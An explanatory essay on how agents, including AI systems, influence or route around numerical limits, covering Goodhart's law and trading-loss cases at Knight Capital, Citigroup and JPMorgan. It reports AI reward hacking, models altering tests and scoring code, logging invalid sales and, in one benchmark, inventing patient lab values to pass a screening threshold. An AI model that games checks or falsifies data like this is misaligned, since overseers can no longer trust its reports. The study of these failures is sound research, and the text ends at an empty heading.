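# Can an agent respect constraints whose triggering it can influence or route around?

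## What a limit protects, what it measures and what the agent can move

Many organisations control risk with numerical limits. A bank stops a trader whose losses for the day pass a set amount, and a company that runs an AI agent may cap what the agent can spend without a person's approval. Such limits are easy to enforce because a computer only has to compare two numbers. But one of those numbers is a measurement, and the person or agent under the limit can often influence it, or do the same harm where nobody is measuring. This problem is decades old in finance and now arises in AI research too. Can an agent in that position respect a limit at all, and which limits still work when the agent would benefit from avoiding them?

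### The four parts of a constraint

A constraint is a rule that bars some outcomes or actions no matter how much they would serve the agent's objective. A constraint that depends on a number has four parts. The *protected quantity* is what the constraint is meant to limit, such as the money a firm has really lost. The *trigger* is the measured quantity that stands in for it. The *threshold* is the value of the trigger at which the constraint takes effect. The *response* is what the system does then, such as blocking an order, alerting a supervisor or shutting the activity down. A *gate* is a check that can stop an action before it takes effect. A *monitor* is a check that observes and reports but doesn't stop anything itself, so it helps only if someone acts on the report in time.

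Suppose a trading agent is rewarded for profit but must stop trading when its marked-to-market loss for the day (its loss with holdings valued at current market prices) reaches $1 million. One morning it buys one million units of a bond at $100 each, so a recorded price fall of $1 is enough to reach the limit. The bond is thinly traded, and on days when nobody trades it, the "current price" used to value it is an estimate or the price of an old trade.

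The protected quantity is the firm's true loss, roughly what it would lose if it had to sell the bonds. The trigger is the loss in the firm's records, the threshold is $1 million and the response is a shutdown. The arrangement works as long as the recorded price stays close to what buyers would pay for a million units. It can fail in four ways.

- The trigger is not connected to anything. The firm computes the loss correctly, but no mechanism links that number to the agent's ability to send orders, and trading carries on.
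- The agent influences the trigger, which means that it changes the measurement without a matching change in the protected quantity. A few small purchases at a high price might hold up the recorded value of the whole position.
- The agent splits the position. If the firm applies the limit to each account separately, the agent can spread the bonds over several accounts so that none of them reaches $1 million while the total loss does.
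- The agent takes risks that the trigger does not measure. It could sell insurance against a rare crash, which brings in steady income and shows little or no loss on an ordinary day.

Splitting and unmeasured risk are both ways of *routing around* the limit. In both, the agent reaches the barred outcome by a course that the trigger does not measure. A missing connection is an engineering fault that a competent test will find, however clever the agent is. The other failures tend to get worse as the agent gets better at its job.

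### Agents and optimisation

The word "agent" has to cover a human trader, a trading firm and an AI system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents broadly enough to include all three, roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. A firm is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay as it is if the pipe grew wider.

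Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so it finds the cheese in 70 percent of cases if it heads right and 30 percent if it heads left. The mouse passes the test if it starts heading left after learning that the odds on the cheese have been reversed.

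To *optimise* is to choose an available action that does better by some objective. The choice need not be perfect or conscious. A trader optimises by planning, and a firm does so partly by promoting the people who make money. An AI system may optimise by reasoning about its task, or its training may already have selected behaviour that does well. An installed thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known. They treat most systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, a method that makes rewarded actions more likely, in the same way. A trading program with no representation of its loss limit can therefore still have habits that keep the limit from taking effect, if training favoured runs in which it never did.

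The definition also helps determine, in disputes over manipulation, whether an agent bought a bond in order to raise its recorded price. A large purchase raises the price of a thinly traded bond whatever the buyer's reason, so the test is whether the agent would have made the same purchase if the firm had valued the position by some other method.

### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower remark in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper on British monetary policy (reprinted in 1984). He said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it, and adds that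 attempts to make the law mathematically precise are recent.

A limit differs slightly from a target because it doesn't reward the trading agent for keeping its recorded loss small. It stops the agent from trading for the rest of the day if the recorded loss reaches $1 million, but a recorded loss of $999,000 does not trigger it. The pressure on the measurement is therefore concentrated near the threshold.

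*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to describe four mechanisms behind the law, and each has a version in the bond example.

- *Regressional*: the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so choosing the best readings also selects favourable errors. An agent that keeps the bonds with the smallest recorded losses will tend to keep some whose recorded prices are too high.
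- *Extremal*: hard optimisation leads outside the range where measure and goal went together. A recorded price may be a fair guide to selling a thousand units and a useless one to selling a million.
- *Causal*: measure and goal share a cause, so raising the measure leaves the goal where it was. Bonds that trade often are usually easy to sell, because many people want them. Trading a bond back and forth between two of one's own accounts raises the volume and produces no buyers.
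- *Adversarial*: the agent manipulates the measure.

As late as 2022, the adversarial mechanism was largely a forecast for AI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when a system optimises hard against a learned score, did not consider it because the models involved were not capable enough, but warned that later ones might be. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, documents several later models that altered the tests or the code that scored their work.

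How much harm comes from optimising a measure depends on how large its rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that what happens to the correlation between the true goal and the measure, as the measure is optimised harder, depends on the tail of the discrepancy between them, meaning how often very large gaps occur. The paper calls Goodhart's law *weak* when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and *strong* when it does damage. An agent gains little by hunting for errors in recorded bond prices if they are never off by more than a few cents. But if they are occasionally off by ten dollars, the bonds with the most flattering prices will mostly be the ones with the ten-dollar errors.

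A limit can fail even when no one cheats. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) derives a corollary for finance: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." Its main case is the Russian crisis of 1998. Most financial institutions had similar risk models, fitted to data from calm years, and many had similar limits. When the crisis hit, volatility in some assets rose from 16 to 40, breaching many of those limits at once. The institutions sold the same volatile assets, which made the price movements larger and left fewer buyers. By this account, the firms did what their limits required, and the risk that the limits were supposed to contain grew.

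### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* means satisfying the letter of an objective or rule while defeating its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples from AI research when they published *Specification gaming* (2020). In the most famous example, OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

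That agent had no general knowledge of races or of what people wanted from it, so it could not have known that it was gaming anything. METR contrasts it with recent models. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 ten times whether one of the model's own plans to inflate its score fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no every time. Explaining the goal better would not have helped much, because o3 already understood it.

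The behaviour also occurs outside video games. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested leading models, mostly from 2025, in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. In one, a sales assistant is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging invalid sales. Every model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. The paper also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the version after this training gamed the specification more often, by between 32 and 170 percent.

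Public rules can be exploited in the same way. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) point out that regulations resemble reward functions because they set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but only partly state their purpose. The researchers simulated 32 real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. They then trained a language model to score highly under those rules without telling it to look for loopholes. Its strategies matched 61 percent of the fixes the authorities later made. The model had probably already read about some of these loopholes, so the result is better evidence that reward pressure leads it to use them than that it discovered them itself.

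### Honest error, gaming and a corrupted measuring device

A trigger can mislead without anyone having gamed it. In an *honest error*, the measurement is wrong but nobody made it wrong for gain, as when the pricing service still shows last week's deal because there has been none since. An agent is *gaming a measure* when the instrument works as designed and the agent finds a course of action that gives a good reading but a bad result. The small purchases at a high price are an example, since the deals are real and the price feed reports them correctly. An agent is *corrupting the measuring device* when it interferes with the instrument, for example by editing the price file or replacing the code that adds up the losses. Both the purchases and the edited file count as influencing the trigger.

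Researchers draw these lines in slightly different places. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "tampering" for improper influence on the process that produces the reward, including false inputs to an intact reward function. In one of its hypothetical cases, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and from then on it stops driving. The bug began as an accidental error, but the car was tampering once it started to rely on it.

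An agent can also falsify the data that a limit checks and present the change as correcting an error. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which AI agents recruited patients for a simulated clinical trial. A screening script admitted patients whose laboratory value was 10.0 or lower. Of the 55 patients on file, 30 qualified and 25 had a value of 10.5, but the instructions required at least 50 invitations a day. One model, Minimax-M2.7, reasoned that the 25 values "might be data entry errors" and replaced them with invented figures between 5.1 and 7.5, although nothing in the records suggested a mistake. The script still applied its threshold correctly, but the values it checked for those patients were now false.

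An experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) shows how to separate overconfidence from the effect of an incentive. Africa and Ting trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition the grade had no effect on the reward, and in the other the grade was the reward. On summarising news articles, self-grades exceeded true performance by about 0.55 through overconfidence alone, when the grade did not affect the reward. The gap rose to about 0.92 when the grade set the reward, so only the increase of about 0.37 can be attributed to the incentive. Africa and Ting also note that gaming calls for a measure that better captures the purpose, whereas manipulation of the measuring process calls for a design in which the agent cannot control that process.

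To choose between the remedies, we have to know which problem we have, and we can't determine that from the readings alone. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof. Let *r* be the true reward in a situation, between 0 and 1, and let the agent observe *C*(*r*), where *C* is the distortion there. Imagine a second world in which the true reward is 1 − *r* and the distortion turns any *x* into *C*(1 − *x*). The agent observes *C*(*r*) in both worlds, but behavior that earns a high true reward in one earns a low true reward in the other. If any distortion is possible, the agent can't tell the two worlds apart, however much data it collects from the same instrument. It needs information from another source, which for the bond could be as simple as asking an independent dealer what it would pay for a million units.

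## Knight Capital: a limit that was not connected to the trading

One way the loss limit in the bond example could fail was that nothing linked it to the agent's ability to send orders. Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had a limit with this flaw on the morning of 1 August 2012. In 45 minutes its software built up positions that eventually cost the firm more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

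### The morning of 1 August 2012

Knight sent many of its orders to the market through a program named SMARS, which took in a customer's "parent" order and sent out smaller "child" orders to fill it. One function inside SMARS, Power Peg, counted the shares as it traded them so that it would stop once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

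In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated that function. A "yes" would start the new function on servers with the new code, but would start Power Peg on any server that still had only the old code.

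Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not send this information to SMARS.

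Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, presumably because it was the most recent change. Those servers still held Power Peg, so the flag now activated it there too, and the problem got worse.

The defective code turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. In 80 of the stocks, Knight now owned about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want (a net long position). In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have and would have to buy back (a net short position).

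### Why the existing limits did not take effect

Knight had set a limit that these trades broke almost immediately. Executions that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order went into an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a gross position limit of $2 million, counting long and short positions together instead of offsetting them. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion gross, more than 3,000 times the limit. They grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so a limit that could stop orders would have taken effect within a second or so. But Knight had not linked the account to any automated control over its orders, so only a person who knew the limit could check the account against it.

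The staff who might have compared positions with the limits used a program called PMON, which displayed positions after the trades had happened and could not block them. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. However, PMON did not display the limits or generate alerts about the firm's exposure. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures that morning were inaccurate. The account collected positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where these were coming from. Knight had no procedure for deciding whether to disconnect SMARS from the market or keep investigating while it traded.

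The faulty installation had produced an earlier warning. From about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, a Knight system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Knight also had automatic checks for erroneous orders, but most of them examined orders on the way into SMARS, and the 212 customer orders were genuine. The fault arose inside SMARS, after those checks, and nothing compared the orders leaving the program with the orders that had entered it. A cap on how far an order's price could differ from the market price applied to the child orders, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included the 212.

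Knight could build a limit that worked, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The firm as a whole had no equivalent.

### What the market access rule requires

A federal rule already required one. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading venue. The table pairs its main requirements, from *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), with what the SEC found at Knight.

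| Paragraph | Requirement | Finding at Knight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (b) | A documented system of controls and supervision for the risks of market access | Incomplete written description; inadequate procedures for installing code and responding to incidents |
| (c)(1)(i) | Reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, in aggregate for each customer and for the broker | No firm-wide threshold linked to the entry of orders |
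| (c)(1)(ii) | Reject erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders of unreasonable price or size | No adequate check between SMARS and the market |
| (d) | Keep the controls under the broker's direct and exclusive control | No breach charged |
| (e) | Review the controls at least once a year; the chief executive certifies that they comply | Reviews overlooked a possible failure of SMARS; the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

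Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC found that Knight's 2011 self-assessment under the rule mostly listed the controls it had and confirmed that they worked as intended. PMON could pass that kind of review because nobody had intended it to stop an order.

In explaining the rule, the SEC (2010) calculated why a person watching a screen is too slow. Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. For the same reason, the SEC wanted brokers to count orders against the limit when they are sent. It rejected a commenter's proposal to count only executed trades and block further orders once those exceeded the limit. It did let brokers count an order at less than its full value where a reasonable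 model shows that many such orders never trade. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that a system that sends an excessive order and immediately tries to cancel it doesn't comply, since the order may trade first.

The rule also deals with limits that a broker applies in several places. Suppose a customer may have $1 million of exposure and trades on five exchanges. The broker can set a limit of $200,000 for each exchange, but it has to assume that the customer has reached all five limits, so it can't raise one on the grounds that another is unused. The total then stays within $1 million however the customer divides the orders. The limit doesn't have to cover everything the customer trades, however. According to the SEC staff, brokers should consider trading in all products when they choose the threshold, but only securities orders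 sent to exchanges and similar venues have to count towards it, so futures and swaps don't use it up.

Paragraph (d) of the rule deals most directly with incentives. Before 2010, some brokers relied on customers to run the risk controls on their own orders. The SEC objected that such a customer "in effect, would be policing itself".

### An accident without an adversary

Nobody at Knight gamed the risk controls, whether by falsifying a measurement, splitting a position to keep it under a limit, or looking for a risk that PMON would miss. The software also did not adapt to the limit in the way that Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent requires, since Power Peg would have sent the same orders whatever the limit on the 33 Account was.

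The case shows the minimum a limit needs even when no agent is optimising against it. The limit must count the firm's total exposure, including orders still waiting to trade. It must act automatically, because the damage can be done before a person works out what is happening. It must also sit at the last point before an order leaves the firm, because an earlier check can't catch a fault that arises after it. A limit on an optimising agent must meet these conditions too, but they would not be enough.

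In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent. A limit on Knight's marked-to-market loss would therefore have depended on prices that its own orders were helping to set. A limit on the size of its position would not have had this weakness.

### Citigroup's basket order of May 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading business made an error far larger on paper that cost about a tenth as much. In May 2024 two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), together fined it about £61.6 million for weaknesses in its controls. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the mistaken order passed through the bank's systems.

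On 2 May 2022 a trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the second. At more than $7,600 a unit, this created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was unavailable, so the system had substituted a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, that was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the basket's actual value.

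Citigroup's order system had two kinds of check. A *hard block* cancels an order, and the trader can't override it. A *soft block* displays a warning that the trader can dismiss, so the person whose order went over the limit decides whether it goes through.

The system put both kinds of warning, 711 in total, in a single window that showed only the first 18 without scrolling. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the rest. The hard blocks, which applied to any single stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final window showed the total value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

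One soft block, with a threshold of $100 million, did apply to the whole basket. It triggered, but its warning showed no value for the basket because of the missing price data. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader would also have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see the warning.

The London desk had no hard block on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had introduced one in 2013. By the time of the error it was set at $4 billion, and it would have cancelled the entire order. The limit on single orders could not do the same, because a cap of $2 billion on each of 349 stocks allows a total of $698 billion, more than the whole mistaken basket. The trader hadn't split the order to get under the cap, but the effect on the total was the same as if someone had.

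Further controls reduced the damage. The trading system rejected seven more orders, worth about $7 billion, and scheduled the rest for gradual sale over the day. Once selling began, other automatic checks suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. One of these checks, which paused trading in a stock after a price move of 15 percent, was weaker than it should have been. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 percent at the start of the pandemic and never reviewed it.

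The human monitors did very little to stop the order. One team was covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation, and it lost $48 million.

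Hard blocks account for only part of the difference from Knight's $460 million. They let through $196 billion, and the gradual selling schedule gave the trader about 14 minutes to notice. Still, the hard blocks stopped every order they covered, while the soft blocks stopped none. The FCA says the trader made an honest mistake, but adds that a hard block on the whole basket also reduces the risk of deliberate abuse. A soft block may prompt an honest trader to look again, but it offers little protection against abuse because it can be dismissed by anyone who wants the trade to go through, including an AI agent with permission to override its own warnings.

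FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, still finds firms that have no reasonable pre-trade limits or that set them at unreasonable levels, according to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Nasdaq Texas found in a settlement that, until July 2025, TD Securities (USA) had no adequate system for recording and reviewing the soft blocks that its traders overrode (FX News Group, *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*).

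## Influencing the measurement: prices, risk models and reports

In two other large trading losses, traders changed the numbers that the limits relied on, which nobody was trying to do at Knight or Citigroup. JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades by its London office, and Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in January 2008 on bets by one trader, Jérôme Kerviel.

### What counts as influence

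We measure an action's influence by comparing the recorded loss and the true loss with what each would have been if the agent had not acted. Let Δ*M* be the change in the recorded loss, which is the measurement, and Δ*Q* the change in the true loss, which is the protected quantity. The influence is Δ*M* − Δ*Q*. If the agent in the bond example makes $300,000 on another trade, both losses fall by $300,000 and the influence is zero. If it persuades the firm to value the million bonds at a price $1 higher, the recorded loss falls by $1 million while the true loss stays the same, so the influence is −$1 million.

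Honest corrections also meet this definition. When a firm replaces an out-of-date price with a current one, the recorded loss changes but the true loss doesn't. Unlike manipulation, a correction brings the measurement closer to the protected quantity. This difference matters because people who want a lower reading usually present the change as a correction, and some believe it is one.

An agent can influence a trigger in four main ways. It can choose the valuation, choose the model that turns positions into a risk figure, trade to move the price the firm records, or time its activity around the check.

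### Choosing the valuation

Suppose dealers offer to buy the bond at $97.50 (the bid) and sell it at $99.50 (the ask). The agent paid $100 each for its million bonds, so its recorded loss depends on where in that range the firm values them.

| Price used | Value per bond | Recorded loss | $1 million limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bid | $97.50 | $2.5 million | Reached |
| Midpoint | $98.50 | $1.5 million | Reached |
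| Ask | $99.50 | $0.5 million | Not reached |

The bonds and the market are the same in all three rows. The limit takes effect at any price of $99 or below, so an agent that may choose any price between the bid and the ask can keep trading by choosing one in the top quarter of that range. Valuing the bonds at the bid gives the figure closest to the true loss, because the bid is what a buyer would pay. Even that figure probably understates the loss on a million bonds, since a sale that large would push the price down.

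In 2012, US accounting rules told firms to use the price between bid and ask that was "most representative of fair value in the circumstances". The rules accepted the midpoint as a convenient standard but did not require it, so firms had some choice of price. By convention, firms also estimated the price for a sale of normal size rather than for their whole holding.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) shows how traders used this freedom. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. In the first three months of 2012, they tripled the portfolio's net size from $51 billion to $157 billion. The trades were so large that other investors nicknamed the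 unknown buyer the "London Whale".

Every afternoon a junior trader valued the portfolio's positions, which numbered more than 100 by March. Until January 2012 he generally used prices at or near the midpoint between bid and ask. Then the portfolio began to lose money on most days, and from late January his recorded values, or marks, moved towards the favourable end of the bid-ask range. For five days in March he kept a spreadsheet of the difference between his marks and the midpoint prices for three of the largest holdings. On 16 March the reported loss for the year was $161 million, but at midpoint prices it would have been at least $593 million. The bank later checked 18 of the marks for the end of March and found 16 at the edge of the bid-ask range, one almost at the edge and one outside it.

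These marks affected a limit much like the one in the bond example, the office's "stop-loss advisory" of $70 million a day. On 16 March the office reported a loss of $3.9 million for the portfolio, but the unreported losses in the spreadsheet grew by more than $100 million that day. At midpoint prices, the portfolio's loss for the day would have been well above $70 million.

A separate group in the office tested the marks at the end of each month. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, later brought a case against the bank. According to its *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)*, one person had about three days to check more than 130 positions and accepted any price within a tolerance band. The group checked each price separately and ignored the size of the position. For one family of US credit indices, the tolerance was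 six basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In mid-March each basis point was worth nearly $50 million to the portfolio, so the traders could move the value of these holdings by almost $300 million and still pass the test.

When the bank's controller reviewed the marks in May, he found them "consistent with industry practices". He accepted a first-quarter loss of $719 million, although midpoint prices gave a loss of $1.2 billion. After investigators listened to recorded phone calls in which the traders disparaged their own marks, the bank concluded that the traders had not acted in good faith and added $660 million to the reported losses. An honest trader could have defended most of the prices, so the bank needed evidence of why the traders had chosen them. The traders declined to speak to the Subcommittee, whose account relies on their calls, messages and emails and on the bank's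 notes of its own interviews.

JPMorgan's Investment Bank held some contracts identical to the London office's and had valued them more accurately throughout, using midpoints from an outside pricing service. Firms on the other side of the London office's trades noticed the difference and disputed as much as $690 million in collateral. The mismarking ended in May, when a senior risk officer ordered the London office to value its positions the way the Investment Bank did.

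### Choosing the risk model

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a set period. JPMorgan's main version used a probability of 95 percent and a period of one day, so losses should have exceeded it on about one day in twenty. Banks estimate VaR with a model because they cannot observe it directly, and different models can give different figures for the same positions.

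The Chief Investment Office had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the bank as a whole had one of $125 million. In mid-January 2012 the office's trades broke both limits, and the bank stayed over its own limit for four days. The bank temporarily raised that limit to $140 million, instead of ordering the traders to sell, while it finished reviewing a new VaR model the office had developed. When the new model took effect on 27 January, it cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million.

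Someone recommended reducing the office's limit to $70 million at the same time, but the bank left it at $95 million. Halving the reading and keeping the threshold has the same effect as doubling the threshold. By 6 April the office's VaR was $68 million under the new model and $192 million under the old one. The office would have been over its limit continuously from mid-January under the old model, but it had no breaches through May under the new one.

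The office's staff justified the new model by saying that the old one overstated the risk. JPMorgan told the Subcommittee that it had not changed the model to let the traders take more risk. But during the breach, the office's chief risk officer had written in an email that the new model was the more important of two remedies. Reviewers approved it hastily, without properly testing it on past data or comparing its results with the old model's. Its developer, who reported to the trading side, ran it on spreadsheets and typed in much of the data by hand. It also contained a calculation error that probably halved the volatility it measured. The bank withdrew the model in May, so whatever the staff believed, it had not made the measurement more accurate. VaR also has mathematical weaknesses, but the problem in this case was that the people who wanted a lower figure had supplied the model.

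The traders' managers had planned for changes of this kind. Banks must hold capital in proportion to their *risk-weighted assets*, a total that counts risky holdings more heavily than safe ones. In December 2011 the office's head of credit trading sent his superior a plan to reduce this total by $13 billion. He expected $7 billion of the reduction to come from changing risk models and only $2 billion from shrinking the portfolio.

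Even a limit based on simple addition depends on which losses are counted. The office had a five-day stop-loss advisory, also of $70 million. The bank added up the last five days' losses but left out any day that had already broken the one-day advisory. Suppose a portfolio lost $80 million on Monday and $15 million on each of the next four days. Its total loss would be $140 million, but the five-day figure would be $60 million, too low to trigger the advisory. The bank explained that counting the excluded days would penalise the business twice. An examiner at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, told the Subcommittee that the bank had deliberately designed the calculation this way.

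Influence on the triggers explains only part of what went wrong. From January to April 2012 the office broke its risk limits and advisories more than 330 times, and managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. A newer measure, which estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad conditions, stood at $6.3 billion at the end of February. The office's chief market risk officer said the figures looked "like garbage". The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The match is partly luck, because the measure was not a forecast, but the traders had also not yet managed to replace the model behind it.

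### Trading to move the recorded price

Suppose the firm no longer lets the agent choose the mark and instead values the bonds at the price of the day's last trade. At $98.50, the recorded loss is $1.5 million. Just before the close, the agent buys another 2,000 bonds at the ask price of $99.50. The recorded loss on its original million bonds falls to $0.5 million, and the limit no longer takes effect. The agent paid $2,000 more for the extra bonds than it would have at $98.50. Even if it sells them the next day at $97.50, it loses only $4,000 on them.

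More generally, suppose the agent already holds *N* units and buys *n* more, raising the last price by Δ*p*. It overpays by about *n*Δ*p* and improves the record by *N*Δ*p*, so each dollar it overpays hides *N*/*n* dollars of loss. In the example, this ratio is 500. For a given purchase, the ratio grows with the position, so hiding losses this way is cheapest for the large holdings that most need a limit. It works best in thin markets, where a small purchase can move the price.

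JPMorgan's London traders used much larger trades. By the end of February 2012 they had sold a net $65 billion of protection on one US credit index, collecting premiums in return for agreeing to pay if companies in the index defaulted. Their position gained value on paper when the market price of this protection fell. On 29 February, just before the month-end test of their marks, they sold $7.17 billion of it, including $4.6 billion in the last three hours. The day's total was nearly 11 times their daily average for the rest of the month and more than 90 percent of the market's net volume that day.

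The traders' average selling price fell from about 119 basis points on 27 February to about 114 on the 29th. Since the testers compared the traders' marks with market prices, a lower market price also made flattering marks easier to defend. On 27 and 28 February, the traders' mark was about four basis points more favourable than the prices they were trading at. On the 29th the gap was 1.3 basis points, the smallest of the month. That evening the senior trader told his manager that month-end price moves had all been adverse, "although we could limit the damage".

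The CFTC (2013) fined JPMorgan $100 million, and the bank admitted that its traders had acted recklessly. The CFTC did not estimate in its order how far the price would have fallen without their sales, and a single day's trading would be weak evidence for such an estimate.

Most US share funds value each holding at the last price on its main exchange. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, a fund with 1,000 IBM shares records them at $172,500 if the last trade of the year is at $172.50, even if the shares are soon trading at $172. *Leaning for the Tape*, a study of many funds by Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues, found that managers made last-minute purchases at the end of a quarter of shares they already held, which inflated the funds' recorded values. The inflation ranged from 0.5 percent a year for funds that held large companies to well over 2 percent for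 those that held small ones.

In *Do Hedge Funds Manipulate Stock Prices?*, Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues looked for the same practice among hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors. For the 25 percent of stocks with the largest hedge fund holdings, they measured *abnormal returns*, the part of a price change that general market movements don't explain. The abnormal return on these stocks was 0.30 percent on the last day of the quarter and -0.25 percent the next day. According to *Hedge funds manipulate stock prices, new research shows* (2012), a news report on the research, the data covered ten years and the price rises were concentrated in the last 20 minutes of trading. Good news about a company would normally have a lasting effect on its share price, so the reversal suggests that something else caused the rise. The pattern was also stronger for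 funds with more to gain from improving their rank among competitors.

Some of this evidence has a rival explanation. A 2014 study by Hu and colleagues, cited in Kim's paper on the same practice, traced year-end price inflation to unusually low selling by institutions rather than aggressive buying. A manager might delay a sale to protect the recorded price, which would still be influence. But investors with no interest in the closing price could produce the same pattern by putting off their sales until January.

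Later data support the view that incentives matter. *Do hedge funds still manipulate stock prices?* (2025) confirms that hedge funds manipulated prices from 2000 to 2010 but finds no evidence that they did from 2011 to 2019. By then investors no longer put more money into funds whose holdings had done well at the end of the quarter, so funds had less to gain from inflating prices. The study also links the decline to action by regulators, so it is hard to say how much the weaker incentive contributed.

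These funds were trying to improve a reported return rather than avoid a limit, but the same arithmetic applies. A rise of 0.30 percent on a holding of about $100 million is worth about $300,000. That would prevent the bond agent's shutdown only if its recorded loss would otherwise have been between $1 million and $1.3 million. But the 0.30 percent is an average over many stocks, and an agent could choose the ones whose prices are easiest to move.

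### Timing activity around the check

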